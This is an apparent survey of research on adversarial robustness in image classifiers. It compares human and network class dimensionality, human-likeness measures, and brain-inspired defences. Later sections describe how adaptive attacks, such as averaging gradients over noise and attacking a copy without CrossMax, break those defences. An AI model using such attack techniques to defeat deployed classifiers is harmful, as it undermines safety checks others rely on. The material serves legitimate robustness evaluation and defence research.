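Salvatore and colleagues used photographs of a class to represent everything that people would accept as a member of it. But people also recognise cats in drawings, through frosted glass and behind heavy static. Reznik and colleagues found that people consistently classified computer-generated pictures that didn't necessarily look natural. The set of images that people accept as cats strictly has all 3,072 dimensions, because a slight change to any colour value leaves a cat looking like a cat. Such slight changes have little effect on the participation ratio, but large changes do affect it. A critic who replied to the paper in a blog post surrounded objects with strong noise that still let people recognise them, and got a ratio of about 250, the same as for the most robust networks.

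The researchers also sampled the two sets differently. They found the network's images by searching from noise, but took the human ones from a collection of photographs. If they had instead collected the photographs that a standard network classifies confidently, the network's ratio would also have been about 10, since it classifies nearly all of them correctly.

The choice of starting point matters a great deal. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that a participation ratio measured on too few samples is too low. When every colour value is known, their approximation reduces to:

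$$\frac{1}{\text{measured ratio}}\approx\frac{1}{\text{number of samples}}+\frac{1}{\text{true ratio}}$$

By this formula, a million images of pure noise would have a measured ratio of about 3,063 on CIFAR-10 and 130,800 at ImageNet's resolution. These are almost exactly the figures for the standard networks. The search apparently moved the noise so little that the final images varied in the same way as the starting ones.

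The same critic started the search from plain, uniform colours and got a ratio of about 3. A uniform colour has only three values (red, green and blue), so this ratio also matches the starting images. For a standard network, the ratio therefore mainly reflects where the search began. The result still shows that confident regions lie very close to every kind of starting image tried, which is the part of the hypothesis that matters most for attacks. It doesn't show that these regions fill most of the space because, as the critic points out, thin threads could pass close to every image and still have almost no volume.

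Starting from random noise and searching for images that people recognise as a cat, as is done for machines, might show that the human set is much larger than photographs imply. At ImageNet's resolution, the ellipsoid model predicts that a 20-dimensional set would be a Euclidean distance of about 158 from random noise. If people confidently recognised a cat after a change of only 30, the model would imply that the set has at least 145,000 dimensions.

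### Does low dimension cause robustness?

The evidence across networks is a correlation between robustness and low dimension, and adversarial training could produce both. It teaches a network to keep its answer when the input changes slightly, which also makes it harder to turn noise into an image that the network confidently labels "cat". The search for such an image then has to make larger changes, and the final images resemble one another more. Low dimension would then be a result of adversarial training rather than the reason it works.

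The confidence threshold may exaggerate the correlation. On ImageNet, Salvatore and colleagues required a probability of 0.8. Standard networks often give more than 0.85 to pictures they classify correctly, but robust ones typically give 0.6 to 0.7. A standard network can therefore reach the threshold on ordinary pictures, while a robust network reaches it only on unusually convincing ones. Setting each network's threshold at its usual confidence on correct answers would remove this difference.

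*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, found the opposite correlation. They searched random flat slices through the space of images for an image that the network would assign to a given class. The larger the set of images assigned to the class, the fewer dimensions a slice needs to hit it. By this measure too, a standard CIFAR-10 network's classes had more than 3,000 dimensions. But networks whose classes had more dimensions were more resistant to random noise and common image damage.

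The two findings can both be true, because Fort and colleagues used a different measure and didn't test attacks. But their results suggest that low dimension isn't good in itself. When they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels, its classes had fewer dimensions, even though it had learned nothing that would help it classify new pictures.

Two other recent explanations don't depend on the size of the classes. One is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has separate directions for, so the features overlap. ResNet-18, for example, computes scores for 1,000 classes from 512 numbers. Ordinary pictures activate few features at once, so the overlap causes little interference, but according to *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), an attacker can activate combinations that never occur in natural data. *Adversarial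 Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports three experiments on small artificial models and a ResNet-18, and concludes that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial inputs.

The other explanation is that training stops too early. Haldar et al. (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence*, argue that a network can fit its training images long before its response to changes that make an image unlike anything in the data has stabilized. They found that much longer training, or a more powerful training algorithm, improved robustness considerably without training on attacked images.

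To separate cause from effect, researchers could measure the participation ratio as such a network trains and check whether it falls before robust accuracy rises, after, or not at all. A stronger test would be to train networks with a penalty on the dimension of their perceptual manifolds but without adversarial training. If low dimension causes robustness, these networks should resist adaptive attacks better than networks trained without the penalty. If they don't, the correlation probably comes from adversarial training.

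### An experiment on people

To find out whether people's classes are much smaller than a network's, researchers would have to sample both in the same way. Each search would start from the same noise, plain colours and photographs, and continue until the person or network confidently accepted the picture as a cat. Reznik and colleagues point out that classifiers learn to distinguish between kinds of object, not between objects and everything else. The people would need a "none of these" button, because a forced choice would impose the same limitation on them.

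Reznik and colleagues' experiment supplies much of the method. Their search needed only scores for each candidate picture, not gradients, and their participants rated each answer as certain, hesitating or guessing. But the search tried 22 candidates per round for up to 500 rounds, and 11,000 candidates for one picture is far too many for a person to judge. A more practical version would compute the changes on an adversarially trained network, since changes computed this way are known to affect people, and show participants only a few pictures along the way. It would miss any pictures that people would accept but that the network's changes never produced.

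The experiment could use 1,000 accepted pictures rather than a million. With 1,000, Chun and colleagues' formula gives a measured ratio of about 10 if the true ratio is 10, about 200 if it is 250, and about 750 if it is 3,060. A measured ratio that stayed near 10 from every starting point would strongly support Salvatore and colleagues. A ratio of a few hundred would mean that the most robust networks already match people on this measure and the remaining difference in robustness has some other cause.

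## Are models that resemble people harder to fool?

Models that resemble people are at best slightly harder to fool, and the advantage depends on which kind of resemblance researchers measure. There is better evidence that adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist attacks, makes some of the model's features more human-like. However, the most robust networks still give many unusual pictures labels that most people reject.

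### Do human-like models resist attacks better?

Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, compared 118 image classifiers on 106 benchmarks from Brain-Score, a public library of tests that compare models with primate vision. They attacked each classifier with AutoAttack at max-norm budgets of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 on the 255-step scale. The usual ImageNet budget of 4 would have left most of the classifiers with almost no correct answers, so their robustness could not have been compared.

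For each classifier, the benchmarks were averaged within three groups. The table shows the maximum share of the variation in robust accuracy that each average explained.

| Group of benchmarks | What they measure | Variation explained | Budgets with a reliable link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | Similarity to recordings from primate visual cortex | 13% | All three |
| Behavioural | Similarity to people's responses | 7.1% | Smallest only |
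| Engineering | Performance on distorted or unfamiliar pictures | 27% | Two smallest |

The engineering score is the best predictor of the three, but it mostly doesn't measure resemblance to people. A classifier can score high by answering correctly, whether or not it reaches its answers the way a person would.

Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness much better than the averages did, and several of these involved texture or shape. Two measure how well a model predicts the responses of neurons in the first two areas of the visual cortex to pictures of textures. Others use pictures that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a bear with the surface of a clock, and measure how often the model classifies them by shape. Many behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with robust accuracy at the two larger budgets, so classifiers that responded more like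 people were often easier to fool.

Testing 106 benchmarks at three budgets gives 318 correlations, about 16 of which would look statistically significant by chance alone. Several separate texture and shape benchmarks are less likely to all stand out by chance. But the collection also included a few adversarially trained networks, and *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) reports that adversarial training makes networks rely more on shape. Adversarial training could therefore raise both shape and robustness scores even if relying on shape does nothing to stop an attack.

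Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) provide a better test of this in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, which compares 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their training. Shape bias is the share of a network's correct answers that follow shape rather than texture on pictures whose shape and texture conflict. It averages 0.96 for people and was 0.21 for a network with standard training. Among networks without adversarial training, shape bias had no reliable relation to accuracy under a PGD attack. Among the adversarially trained ones, accuracy under attack was highest when shape bias was about 0.5, well below the human average, and was lower on either side. Gavrikov and Keuper caution that their adversarially trained networks all used nearly the same settings, so they can't rule out that shape bias has some effect.

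A model can even become more robust while becoming less like people. Gavrikov and Keuper cite an earlier finding that people recognise objects using a band of detail one octave wide, meaning that the coarsest detail is twice the size of the finest. Networks use a wider band, and adversarial training seems to widen it further.

People and models find some of the same pictures difficult. According to *Image recognition time for humans predicts adversarial vulnerability for models*, models are easier to attack on pictures that people need several seconds to recognise than on pictures they recognise quickly, and defences help less on the pictures that take people longer. Test sets contain mostly easy pictures, so they probably overstate how well defences would work elsewhere. However, these results compare pictures rather than models, so they don't show that a more human-like model would be harder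 to fool.

### Pictures that divide two models

To find out whether robust models are more human-like, researchers need pictures on which models disagree. Good classifiers give mostly the same answers on ordinary photographs, so photographs are a poor way to tell which model is closer to people. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, introduced the method of designing images to cause disagreement. For models $A$ and $B$ and two classes $a$ and $b$, the basic score of an image $x$ is:

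$$c(x)=\min\{p_A(a\mid x),\ p_B(b\mid x)\}$$

The score is high only if model $A$ confidently answers $a$ while model $B$ confidently answers $b$. The researchers started from random noise and changed it step by step to raise a slightly more complex version of this score. At least one of the models must be wrong about the result.

In a CIFAR-10 experiment, 60 people rated how likely each of the ten classes was to be present in an image. Images that two ordinary networks classified differently generally looked meaningless to people. Two adversarially trained networks predicted people's ratings better than ordinary networks did, which supports the claim that robust models are more human-like. A hybrid network, which had learned how likely an image is as well as what it shows, predicted the ratings better still. None of the seven models predicted a person's ratings as well as other people's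 ratings did.

Reznik and colleagues applied the method to four much stronger classifiers, all adversarially trained on ImageNet. Earlier images that divided two robust networks had often been unrecognisable to people. That is a less direct test of where the networks draw the line between two classes, so Reznik and colleagues searched only among pictures that an image generator called BigGAN could produce. The generator turns 128 random numbers and a mixture of two classes into a picture. A search program proposed settings for the generator, scored the pictures with both classifiers, and moved its next proposals towards the settings that had worked best. It tried to minimise:

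$$-\log p_A(a\mid x)-\log p_B(b\mid x)$$

This value approaches zero only when both classifiers are nearly certain of their different answers. Four classifiers make six pairs, and there are 56 ways to assign each pair two different classes from a set of eight, which ranged from lions to container ships. The researchers ran at least eight searches for each combination and kept the three most controversial pictures, giving 6 × 56 × 3 = 1,008 pictures. Ten people judged each one.

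Each classifier agreed with people only about half the time on pictures designed to make it disagree with another classifier. Agreement was no higher on pictures that all ten people had put in the same class, or when people said they were certain of their answers, so unclear pictures don't explain the result.

How the researchers selected the pictures explains much of the score near 50 per cent. Even if two classifiers each matched people on 99 out of 100 ordinary pictures, they would average 50 per cent on the pictures on which they disagreed. The score therefore shows that a search can find pictures that each classifier gets wrong, but not how common those mistakes are.

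One classifier could have scored much higher if it had been much more human-like than the others. When Reznik and colleagues simulated participants who shared one classifier's preferences, that classifier agreed with them 85.5 to 87.9 per cent of the time. But the four classifiers could not all have scored this high at once.

The 17 robust classifiers not used in the search are a fairer test. Their agreement with participants averaged 67.3 per cent, 14 points below participants' agreement with one another, and the best reached only 73.2 per cent. The original four scored about the same, between 64.6 and 72.0 per cent, on pictures designed to make other classifiers disagree. Being the target of the search therefore lowered their agreement with participants by roughly 15 to 20 points.

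Even the fairer test is probably somewhat harder for the classifiers than for people. All the classifiers had been adversarially trained on ImageNet, so the 17 are likely to share some of the mistakes that the search was designed to find in the four. The 67.3 per cent is not an estimate of how often they would agree with people on everyday pictures.

Among the 17 classifiers, the more robust ones were no better at predicting people's choices. With so few models, a correlation would have to be about 0.5 to stand out from chance, so a weaker relation could exist. The experiment shows that robust classifiers differ from people, but it included no ordinary classifiers, so it can't show whether adversarial training made the robust ones more like people.

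### Inputs that a model treats as identical

*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) compared robust and ordinary networks. A model metamer is an input that produces nearly the same activity at some stage of a model as a particular picture or sound, although it may look or sound quite different to a person. To make one, the researchers recorded the activity that a photograph produced at the chosen stage, then altered random noise until its activity at that stage matched. Later stages receive the same information from both inputs, so the network gives both the same label.

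If a model ignores only what people ignore, people should be able to recognise its metamers. About 20 people in each experiment sorted the pictures into 16 categories. They recognised metamers from the early stages of ordinary networks, but did little better than chance on those from the last stages, many of which looked like noise. Networks trained to recognise speech gave similar results.

Adversarial training made the metamers much more recognisable, though never as recognisable as natural pictures. Training on random changes of the same size didn't help. Whether a network had received adversarial training mattered much more than how robust it was. Across 26 vision models, some adversarially trained and some not, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.73, mostly because the adversarially trained group scored higher on both. In a separate set of 25 adversarially trained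 models, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also found two networks without adversarial training that were about equally robust, though one had much more recognisable metamers.

They explain this by comparing sets of inputs. Let $I_H(x)$ be the inputs that a person can't tell apart from $x$, and $I_M(x)$ the model's metamers of $x$. Let $C_H(x)$ and $C_M(x)$ be the inputs that the person and the model put in the same class as $x$. The two tests then require different things:

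$$\text{robustness: } I_H(x)\subseteq C_M(x)\qquad\qquad\text{recognisable metamers: } I_M(x)\subseteq C_H(x)$$

A model is robust if its answer stays the same when a picture changes in ways people can't see. Its metamers are recognisable if people give the same answer for pictures that the model represents identically. A network that answered "cat" to everything would be perfectly robust, but static could be one of its metamers for a cat. A network that copied its input would pass the metamer test, because each picture's only metamer would be itself, but it couldn't recognise anything. Adversarial training directly enforces only robustness, so its partial success in making metamers recognisable is an empirical finding and not a consequence of the definitions.

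Most of the mismatch comes from peculiarities of individual networks. Like people, other networks generally failed to recognise metamers made from an ordinary network's late stages, and the metamers that people recognised most easily were largely the ones that other networks recognised. This fits Reznik and colleagues' finding that a classifier agreed with people least on pictures designed around its own mistakes. People might have similar peculiarities, but nobody can compute metamers for a person. Feather and colleagues doubt that these peculiarities are unavoidable, because changes to training and design reduced them in networks.

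### Do robust models make decisions as a monkey's brain does?

Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, compared networks with two monkeys using 3,200 ordinary pictures of objects in eight classes. They had recordings of 100 neurons per animal, from the inferior temporal cortex and V4, an earlier visual area. For each pair of classes, such as boats and planes, they found the weighted sum of a monkey's neural responses that best separated the two. This gave each picture a score for how far the monkey's activity leaned towards "boat" or "plane". They did the same with the activity of a network's second-to-last layer, then correlated the network's scores with the monkey's for pictures of the same class.

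The correlation is high if the boats that produce the most plane-like activity in the monkey also do so in the network. Noise in the recordings would lower it, so the researchers split each set of neurons or units in half and measured how well the halves agreed:

$$\rho=\frac{r_{\text{between}}}{r_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $r_{\text{between}}$ is the average correlation between halves from different observers, and $r_{\text{within}}$ is the average for halves from the same observer. If these were 0.3 and 0.6, for example, the corrected value would be 0.5.

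The two monkeys had a correlation of 0.57 with each other. Forty-three ordinary networks averaged 0.29 with the monkeys and nine adversarially trained ones averaged 0.27, so adversarial training brought no improvement by this measure. It did make networks more alike, since the adversarially trained ones averaged 0.69 with one another. In Reznik and colleagues' experiment, the 17 robust classifiers agreed with one another only 67.2 per cent of the time, about as often as they agreed with people, but that experiment used pictures found by searching for disagreements between robust classifiers.

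This result seems to conflict with Guo and colleagues' earlier finding that an adversarially trained network was the best of several at predicting a monkey's neurons. The results may differ because the experiments used the networks differently. Researchers who fit a network to neurons can choose whatever combination of its features best predicts the recordings, while Qian and colleagues used the combination that best separates two classes. A network could contain features that predict neurons well but rely on different ones to classify pictures. Two monkeys are also a small sample for a general conclusion, and they were only looking at the pictures, not classifying them.

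### Do models and people make the same mistakes?

Two systems can be equally accurate and still fail on different pictures. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) measures how far their mistakes coincide using error consistency, which corrects for the overlap expected by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of pictures that the person and the model both get right or both get wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their mistakes were unrelated. If each is right 80 per cent of the time, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.64 + 0.04, or 68 per cent. If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 84 per cent, $\kappa$ is 0.16/0.32, or 0.5.

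In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) used this measure on pictures with distortions such as blur, noise and low contrast. They also measured how often a person and a model chose the same wrong label when both were wrong. Amounts of blur and noise can't be compared directly, so they grouped 65 combinations of distortion and strength by how much each lowered human accuracy. They left out the group in which people were only guessing.

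Models trained on pictures and text made the most consistently human-like mistakes. Convolutional networks came closer to people than vision transformers when the distortion was mild, but transformers came closer when it was severe. Under heavy blur or noise, the error consistency between convolutional networks and people was almost zero. No model's overall pattern of errors matched people's as closely as people's patterns matched one another.

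Error consistency ($\kappa$) has some weaknesses as a measure of resemblance. Qian and colleagues show that if two systems' accuracies differ by $d$, $\kappa$ can be at most $(1-d)^2/(1+d^2)$. A model that is 30 percentage points more accurate than people therefore can't score above 0.45, however similar its mistakes. Two models that overuse the same answer can also look more alike than they are. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) reanalysed 52 networks using the same collection of human data as Xu and colleagues, and found that every network's confidence interval overlapped a neighbouring network's. Xu and colleagues' comparisons between families of models are therefore more reliable than their ranking of individual models.

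Xu and colleagues tested distortions, not attacks, so their results don't show whether the models with the most human-like mistakes are also harder to fool. Running AutoAttack on the same models would test this more directly than Hoak and colleagues' broad averages do, if the comparison separated adversarially trained models from the rest.

### How can robust models steer human perception?

Changes to a picture computed on adversarially trained networks can make people report a different animal, even though such networks often disagree with people about what a picture shows. Both findings can hold because a network can match people on which changes make an animal look more like a dog without matching them on how much change is needed before they call it one. Suppose that a person and a network both become more likely to answer "dog" as an animal's muzzle gets longer, but the person switches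 from "cat" to "dog" at five centimetres and the network at eight. An attacker who follows the network's gradient and stretches the muzzle to ten centimetres will change both answers. Someone looking for a picture that the two classify differently will stop at six centimetres, where the person answers "dog" and the network still classifies the animal as a cat.

Reznik and colleagues suggest why the boundaries differ. Adversarial training teaches a network to keep its answer within a small distance of each training picture, but doesn't directly constrain its answers to pictures farther away, and their controversial stimuli didn't have to stay close to any photograph. This can't be the whole explanation, because Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo's network was trained at a Euclidean budget of 3 and could still be used to steer people effectively at 30. Some of what adversarial training teaches evidently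 carries over to larger changes, even if the exact position of the boundaries does not.

Networks that learn what pictures of each class look like, rather than only how to tell the classes apart, might draw the boundaries between classes more as people do. The hybrid network's success on CIFAR-10 is some evidence for this, but nobody has shown that it holds for ImageNet. Reznik and colleagues have released their pictures and all the human judgements, so researchers could test such networks, and the ordinary classifiers missing from the study, without recruiting new participants.

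## Do defences copied from biological vision hold up?

Defences copied from biological vision mostly don't hold up. Networks that imitate parts of the visual system usually resist weak attacks better than ordinary networks, but the advantage shrinks sharply when the attack is stronger or designed for the defence. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 62 to 11 per cent for the most thoroughly tested recent example. Adversarial training, which doesn't imitate the brain, still does much better.

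### The case for copying the brain

In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) make the fullest case that engineers should find and copy the mechanisms that make brains robust. Like Ilyas and colleagues, they attribute adversarial vulnerability to predictive but fragile patterns in the training data. Ordinary training doesn't penalise a network for using such patterns, whereas evolution has had a very long time to select visual systems that work in the real world.

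Their plan begins with a "digital twin", a network trained to predict how an animal's neurons respond to any picture. Researchers could then take the twin apart, which they can't do with the animal. Mineault and colleagues estimate that predicting 80 per cent of the explainable variation in a neuron's responses would take about 3 hours of recording in a macaque's primary visual cortex (V1), where visual signals first reach the cortex, and about 26 hours in V4, a later area. But these estimates are for photographs similar to the ones used in training, and a twin that is accurate on those could still be wrong about attacked pictures. Similarly, the two networks that Prince and colleagues compared predicted neurons' responses about equally well but differed greatly in how well they controlled those neurons.

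The main objection to copying biological vision comes from attacks on monkey neurons. Guo and colleagues found that every site they recorded in the inferior temporal cortex was sensitive to small computed changes to an image, and that they could find such changes for any starting picture. If these neurons are no more robust than the units of an adversarially trained network, copying them may add nothing.

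Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, reply that a system can be robust even if its individual units are not. Guo and colleagues computed a separate attack for each site, and a change that strongly affects one neuron may barely affect a decision that depends on thousands. This is a good reason not to infer fragile perception from fragile neurons. However, Lonnqvist and colleagues assume that the altered pictures didn't fool the monkey, which nobody tested. Their reply also creates a difficulty for the programme, because copying the responses of a few hundred neurons may miss robustness that depends on how a large population works together. Mineault and colleagues call for recordings of how neurons respond to attacked pictures, and regard the lack of them as a bottleneck.

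### Responses that vary at random

A neuron responds slightly differently each time an animal sees the same picture. In an awake monkey, the variance of the spike count is about equal to the mean, so a neuron that averages nine spikes typically varies by about three.

Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, studied how this kind of noise protects a network. Noise spreads the network's responses to one picture into a cloud. If an attack shifts the responses by less than the width of the cloud, the clouds for the clean and attacked pictures overlap. Later layers then can't reliably separate the two, so the network tends to give the same answer for both. Adversarial training instead keeps the effect of a small change from growing large as it passes through the layers.

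Noise also makes clean pictures harder to classify, so only a limited amount helps. When the researchers added noise to a speech recogniser just after its model of the ear, a medium amount gave the best robust accuracy. Noise helped even when they used it only during training. It couldn't have been confusing the attacker then, so at least part of the benefit was real. But the benefit was largest against weak attacks, and the researchers' main comparison of image networks used max-norm budgets of only 0.25 and 1 on the 255-step scale.

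Noise makes robustness harder to measure because the gradient changes every time the attacker computes it. The usual remedy is to average many gradients for the same picture:

$$g(x)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_x L\big(f(x;r_k),y\big)$$

Here $r_k$ is one random draw of the network's noise and $K$ is the number of draws. The random part of the average shrinks with the square root of $K$, so 100 draws reduce it tenfold. An attack that uses too few draws moves almost at random, and the tester may mistake its failure for robustness.

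### Filters from visual cortex

Networks whose early layers resemble macaque primary visual cortex (V1) tend to be more robust. In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) therefore replaced the first layers of several classifiers with a fixed model of V1. This model consists of Gabor filters, which respond to edges and stripes of a particular width and angle, followed by neuron-like noise. They set the mix of widths and angles from measurements of real neurons. On a combined benchmark of attacks and common image damage, the resulting VOneNets beat the original classifiers by 18 per cent and the best existing methods by 3 per cent.

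In *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, Su and Kempe (2023) found that the original attacks had used only a sixteenth of the usual budget. They tested the V1 model on CIFAR-10 at the full budget of 8/255, using AutoAttack and a 20-step PGD attack that averaged ten gradients at each step. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Network | Clean pictures | AutoAttack | PGD with averaged gradients |
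|---|---|---|---|
| V1 filters with neuron-like noise | 58.7 | 27.6 | 9.5 |
| V1 filters without noise | 64.4 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Random filters with neuron-like noise | 68.3 | 11.3 | 0.1 |
| Wavelet filters with uniform noise | 46.1 | 39.9 | 24.8 |
| Adversarial training | 58.1 | 26.2 | 31.5 |

On AutoAttack alone, the V1 model would have scored slightly higher than adversarial training. The fair comparison uses each network's lower score, which is 26.2 per cent for adversarial training and 9.5 per cent for the V1 model, slightly below the 10 per cent that a program would get by giving every picture the same label.

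Noise alone and the filters alone gave almost no protection, and combining them gave a little. The survey *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024) reports that in the original study, VOneNets with a component removed still beat the ordinary network. The original study used weaker attacks, which probably explains much of the difference between the results.

The wavelet network's result is harder to reconcile with the idea of copying the brain. Its filters come from a standard mathematical transform that splits a picture into patterns of different sizes and angles, and they were not fitted to monkey data. The network was still much more robust than the V1 model, although it lost more than 12 percentage points of accuracy on clean pictures. Su and Kempe used a small three-layer network, so a larger one might do better with either kind of filter. Their attack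 was also fairly weak, and a stronger one could lower both scores further.

### The pattern of activity in mouse cortex

Other researchers have copied a statistical property of V1. When a mouse looks at many pictures, its neurons' activity varies strongly in a few directions and progressively less in others. If the directions are ranked by how much the activity varies along them, the variance in the $n$th direction is roughly:

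$$\lambda_n\propto n^{-\alpha},\qquad \alpha\approx 1$$

The hundredth direction has a hundredth as much variance as the first when $\alpha=1$, and a ten-thousandth as much when $\alpha=2$. One theory is that an $\alpha$ just above 1 lets the neurons represent as much detail as possible without responding abruptly to tiny changes in the picture.

Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020), in *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, added a training penalty that pushed networks towards the brain-like pattern, $\alpha=1$. This made the networks more resistant to attacks on MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits, even though they weren't trained on attacked images. But a penalty on how quickly the loss changed with the input worked better. The networks trained with that penalty didn't have the brain-like pattern, so the pattern isn't necessary for robustness.

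A brain-like spectrum, in which the variance along the $n$th principal component of neural activity falls roughly as $1/n$, may not be the best choice for robustness. Gerum, Pirlot and colleagues (2022), in *Different Spectral Representations in Optimized Artificial Neural Networks and Brains*, pushed networks towards spectra of $1/n^\alpha$ with a range of exponents. The networks were often more robust to adversarial attack with $\alpha$ around 2 or 3, including convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. They suggest that a brain may need a more varied representation because it does many tasks, while their networks did only one.

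Both groups used single-step attacks and 40 steps of PGD. As they write the PGD step, each pixel moves in proportion to the gradient instead of by a fixed amount. A network could therefore look more robust because its gradients were small, a problem that multiplying a classifier's weights can also cause. Small gradients probably don't explain the whole benefit, because it also appeared under the single-step attack, which moves every pixel by the full budget. An attack that doesn't depend on the size of the gradient at any stage would settle the question.

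### Training networks on brain recordings

Researchers can train a network to classify pictures and match recorded brain activity at the same time, instead of choosing a feature of the brain to copy. In one method, they measure how similarly an animal's neurons respond to each pair of pictures, then penalise the network if its own pattern of similarities differs. Mineault and colleagues collected the results of several such experiments.

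| Recordings | Test | Reported gain over ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| About 8,000 neurons in mouse V1 | Random noise | 12.9–22.5% |
| 188 neurons in macaque inferior temporal cortex | PGD, max-norm budget of 0.001 or 0.002 | 11.1–20.9% |
| 458 neurons in macaque V1 | Common image damage | 9.0% |

Only the middle row involves an attack, and its budgets are about 1/16 to 1/8 of the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255. The V1 model lost most of its advantage when Su and Kempe raised the budget. Nobody appears to have published a comparable adaptive test of networks trained on recordings.

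More recently, *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* reports that guiding networks with brain recordings makes them more robust; *Monkey upload* describes training a network to match several stages of the macaque visual system rather than V1 alone, partly because V1 responds to simple features and its recordings are noisy.

Mineault and colleagues simulated how much this approach could achieve with better data. They trained a robust network to stand in for the brain, then trained a second network to match its internal activity on clean inputs. On a small artificial dataset, the second network's robust accuracy was 62 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for ordinary training and 68 per cent for adversarial training. So a network can pick up robustness from clean examples alone. But in a similar simulation on CIFAR-10, the benefit shrank and eventually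 disappeared as they added noise to the recorded activity. Real recordings are noisy, so one reason to build a digital twin first is that its predictions would average out some of the noise.

### Eye movements and feedback

Eye movements give the brain many slightly different versions of an object, and an attack would have to work on all of them. *Foveated Retinotopy Improves Classification and Localization in Convolutional Neural Networks* describes networks that sample pictures more finely in the centre, as the eye does. The paper tests them with an attack that chooses the most damaging rotation or zoom instead of altering individual pixels. This is a sensible model of ordinary viewing, but it doesn't show how well the networks would withstand AutoAttack. Experiments on monkeys by Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues suggest that eye movements offer limited protection if the attacker knows where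 the viewer will look.

There is less evidence about feedback. One weak clue comes from CORnet-S, a classifier whose recurrent connections let it reprocess its own earlier activity. In Mineault and colleagues' summary, adding the V1 model raised its accuracy under attack by 36.4 per cent, compared with 37.1 per cent for ResNet-50, which has no such connections. If recurrence had already made CORnet-S robust, the V1 model should have helped it less. But recurrence is only one form of feedback. A brain may also use feedback to compare a picture with what it expects to see, which is closer to how generative classifiers work.

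### Ensemble everything everywhere

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) combined several of these ideas in one defence and reported scores near the top of the RobustBench leaderboard without adversarial training.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan based their defence on eye movements and on the blurring of objects away from the centre of vision. The defence makes four versions of a CIFAR-10 picture, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side. It adds random noise to each, shifts it by up to three pixels, and slightly changes its contrast and colour. It then enlarges the versions to the same size and gives them all to the network at once.

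Next, the defence takes an answer from many layers of the network, not just the last. The researchers had found that when an attack makes the final layer classify a picture of a dog as a car, most of the earlier layers still classify it as a dog. Fooling many layers at once should be harder than fooling only the last.

Finally, a voting rule called CrossMax combines the answers. A simple average would let one badly fooled layer outvote the rest. Suppose that three layers give these scores to a picture of a dog, and an attack has fooled layer C:

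| | Dog | Car | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Layer B | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Layer C | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Average | 1.7 | 4 | 1 |

The average says "car". CrossMax works in three steps.

1. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores. Layer A becomes (0, −2, −1), layer B (0, −1, −2) and layer C (−10, 0, −9).
2. It subtracts each class's highest remaining score from that class. Dog and car don't change, because their highest score is already 0. The scores for cat become 0, −1 and −8.
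3. It takes the middle score for each class, which gives 0 for dog, −1 for car and −1 for cat. The answer is "dog".

The vote across layers uses the third-highest score instead of the middle one, but the principle is the same. The table shows the robust accuracies that Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported under the version of AutoAttack for networks with random parts.

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
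|---|---|---|
| Several resolutions only | 41.4% | 25.0% |
| With CrossMax across layers | 53.1% | 46.3% |
| Three such networks combined | 71.9% | 48.2% |
| The same, with light adversarial training | 78.1% | 51.3% |
| Best leaderboard entry at the time | 73.7% | 42.7% |

The new defence's CIFAR-10 scores come from only 128 pictures, so each could be off by seven or eight percentage points by chance. That is more than the defence's apparent lead over the best leaderboard entry.

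### What an adaptive attack found

Zhang and colleagues trained the defence with the code its inventors had released, then attacked it, starting with PGD. Each later row of the table adds an improvement to the attack in the row above.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
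| Gradients averaged over the noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The scores fell to 10.9 and 13.6 per cent when a picture counted as safe only if it survived both this attack and a second adaptive one. The CIFAR-10 score is less than a quarter of the leaderboard score for Mądry and colleagues' early adversarially trained network. The tests used only 100 pictures from each dataset, but chance can't explain a drop of 50 points.

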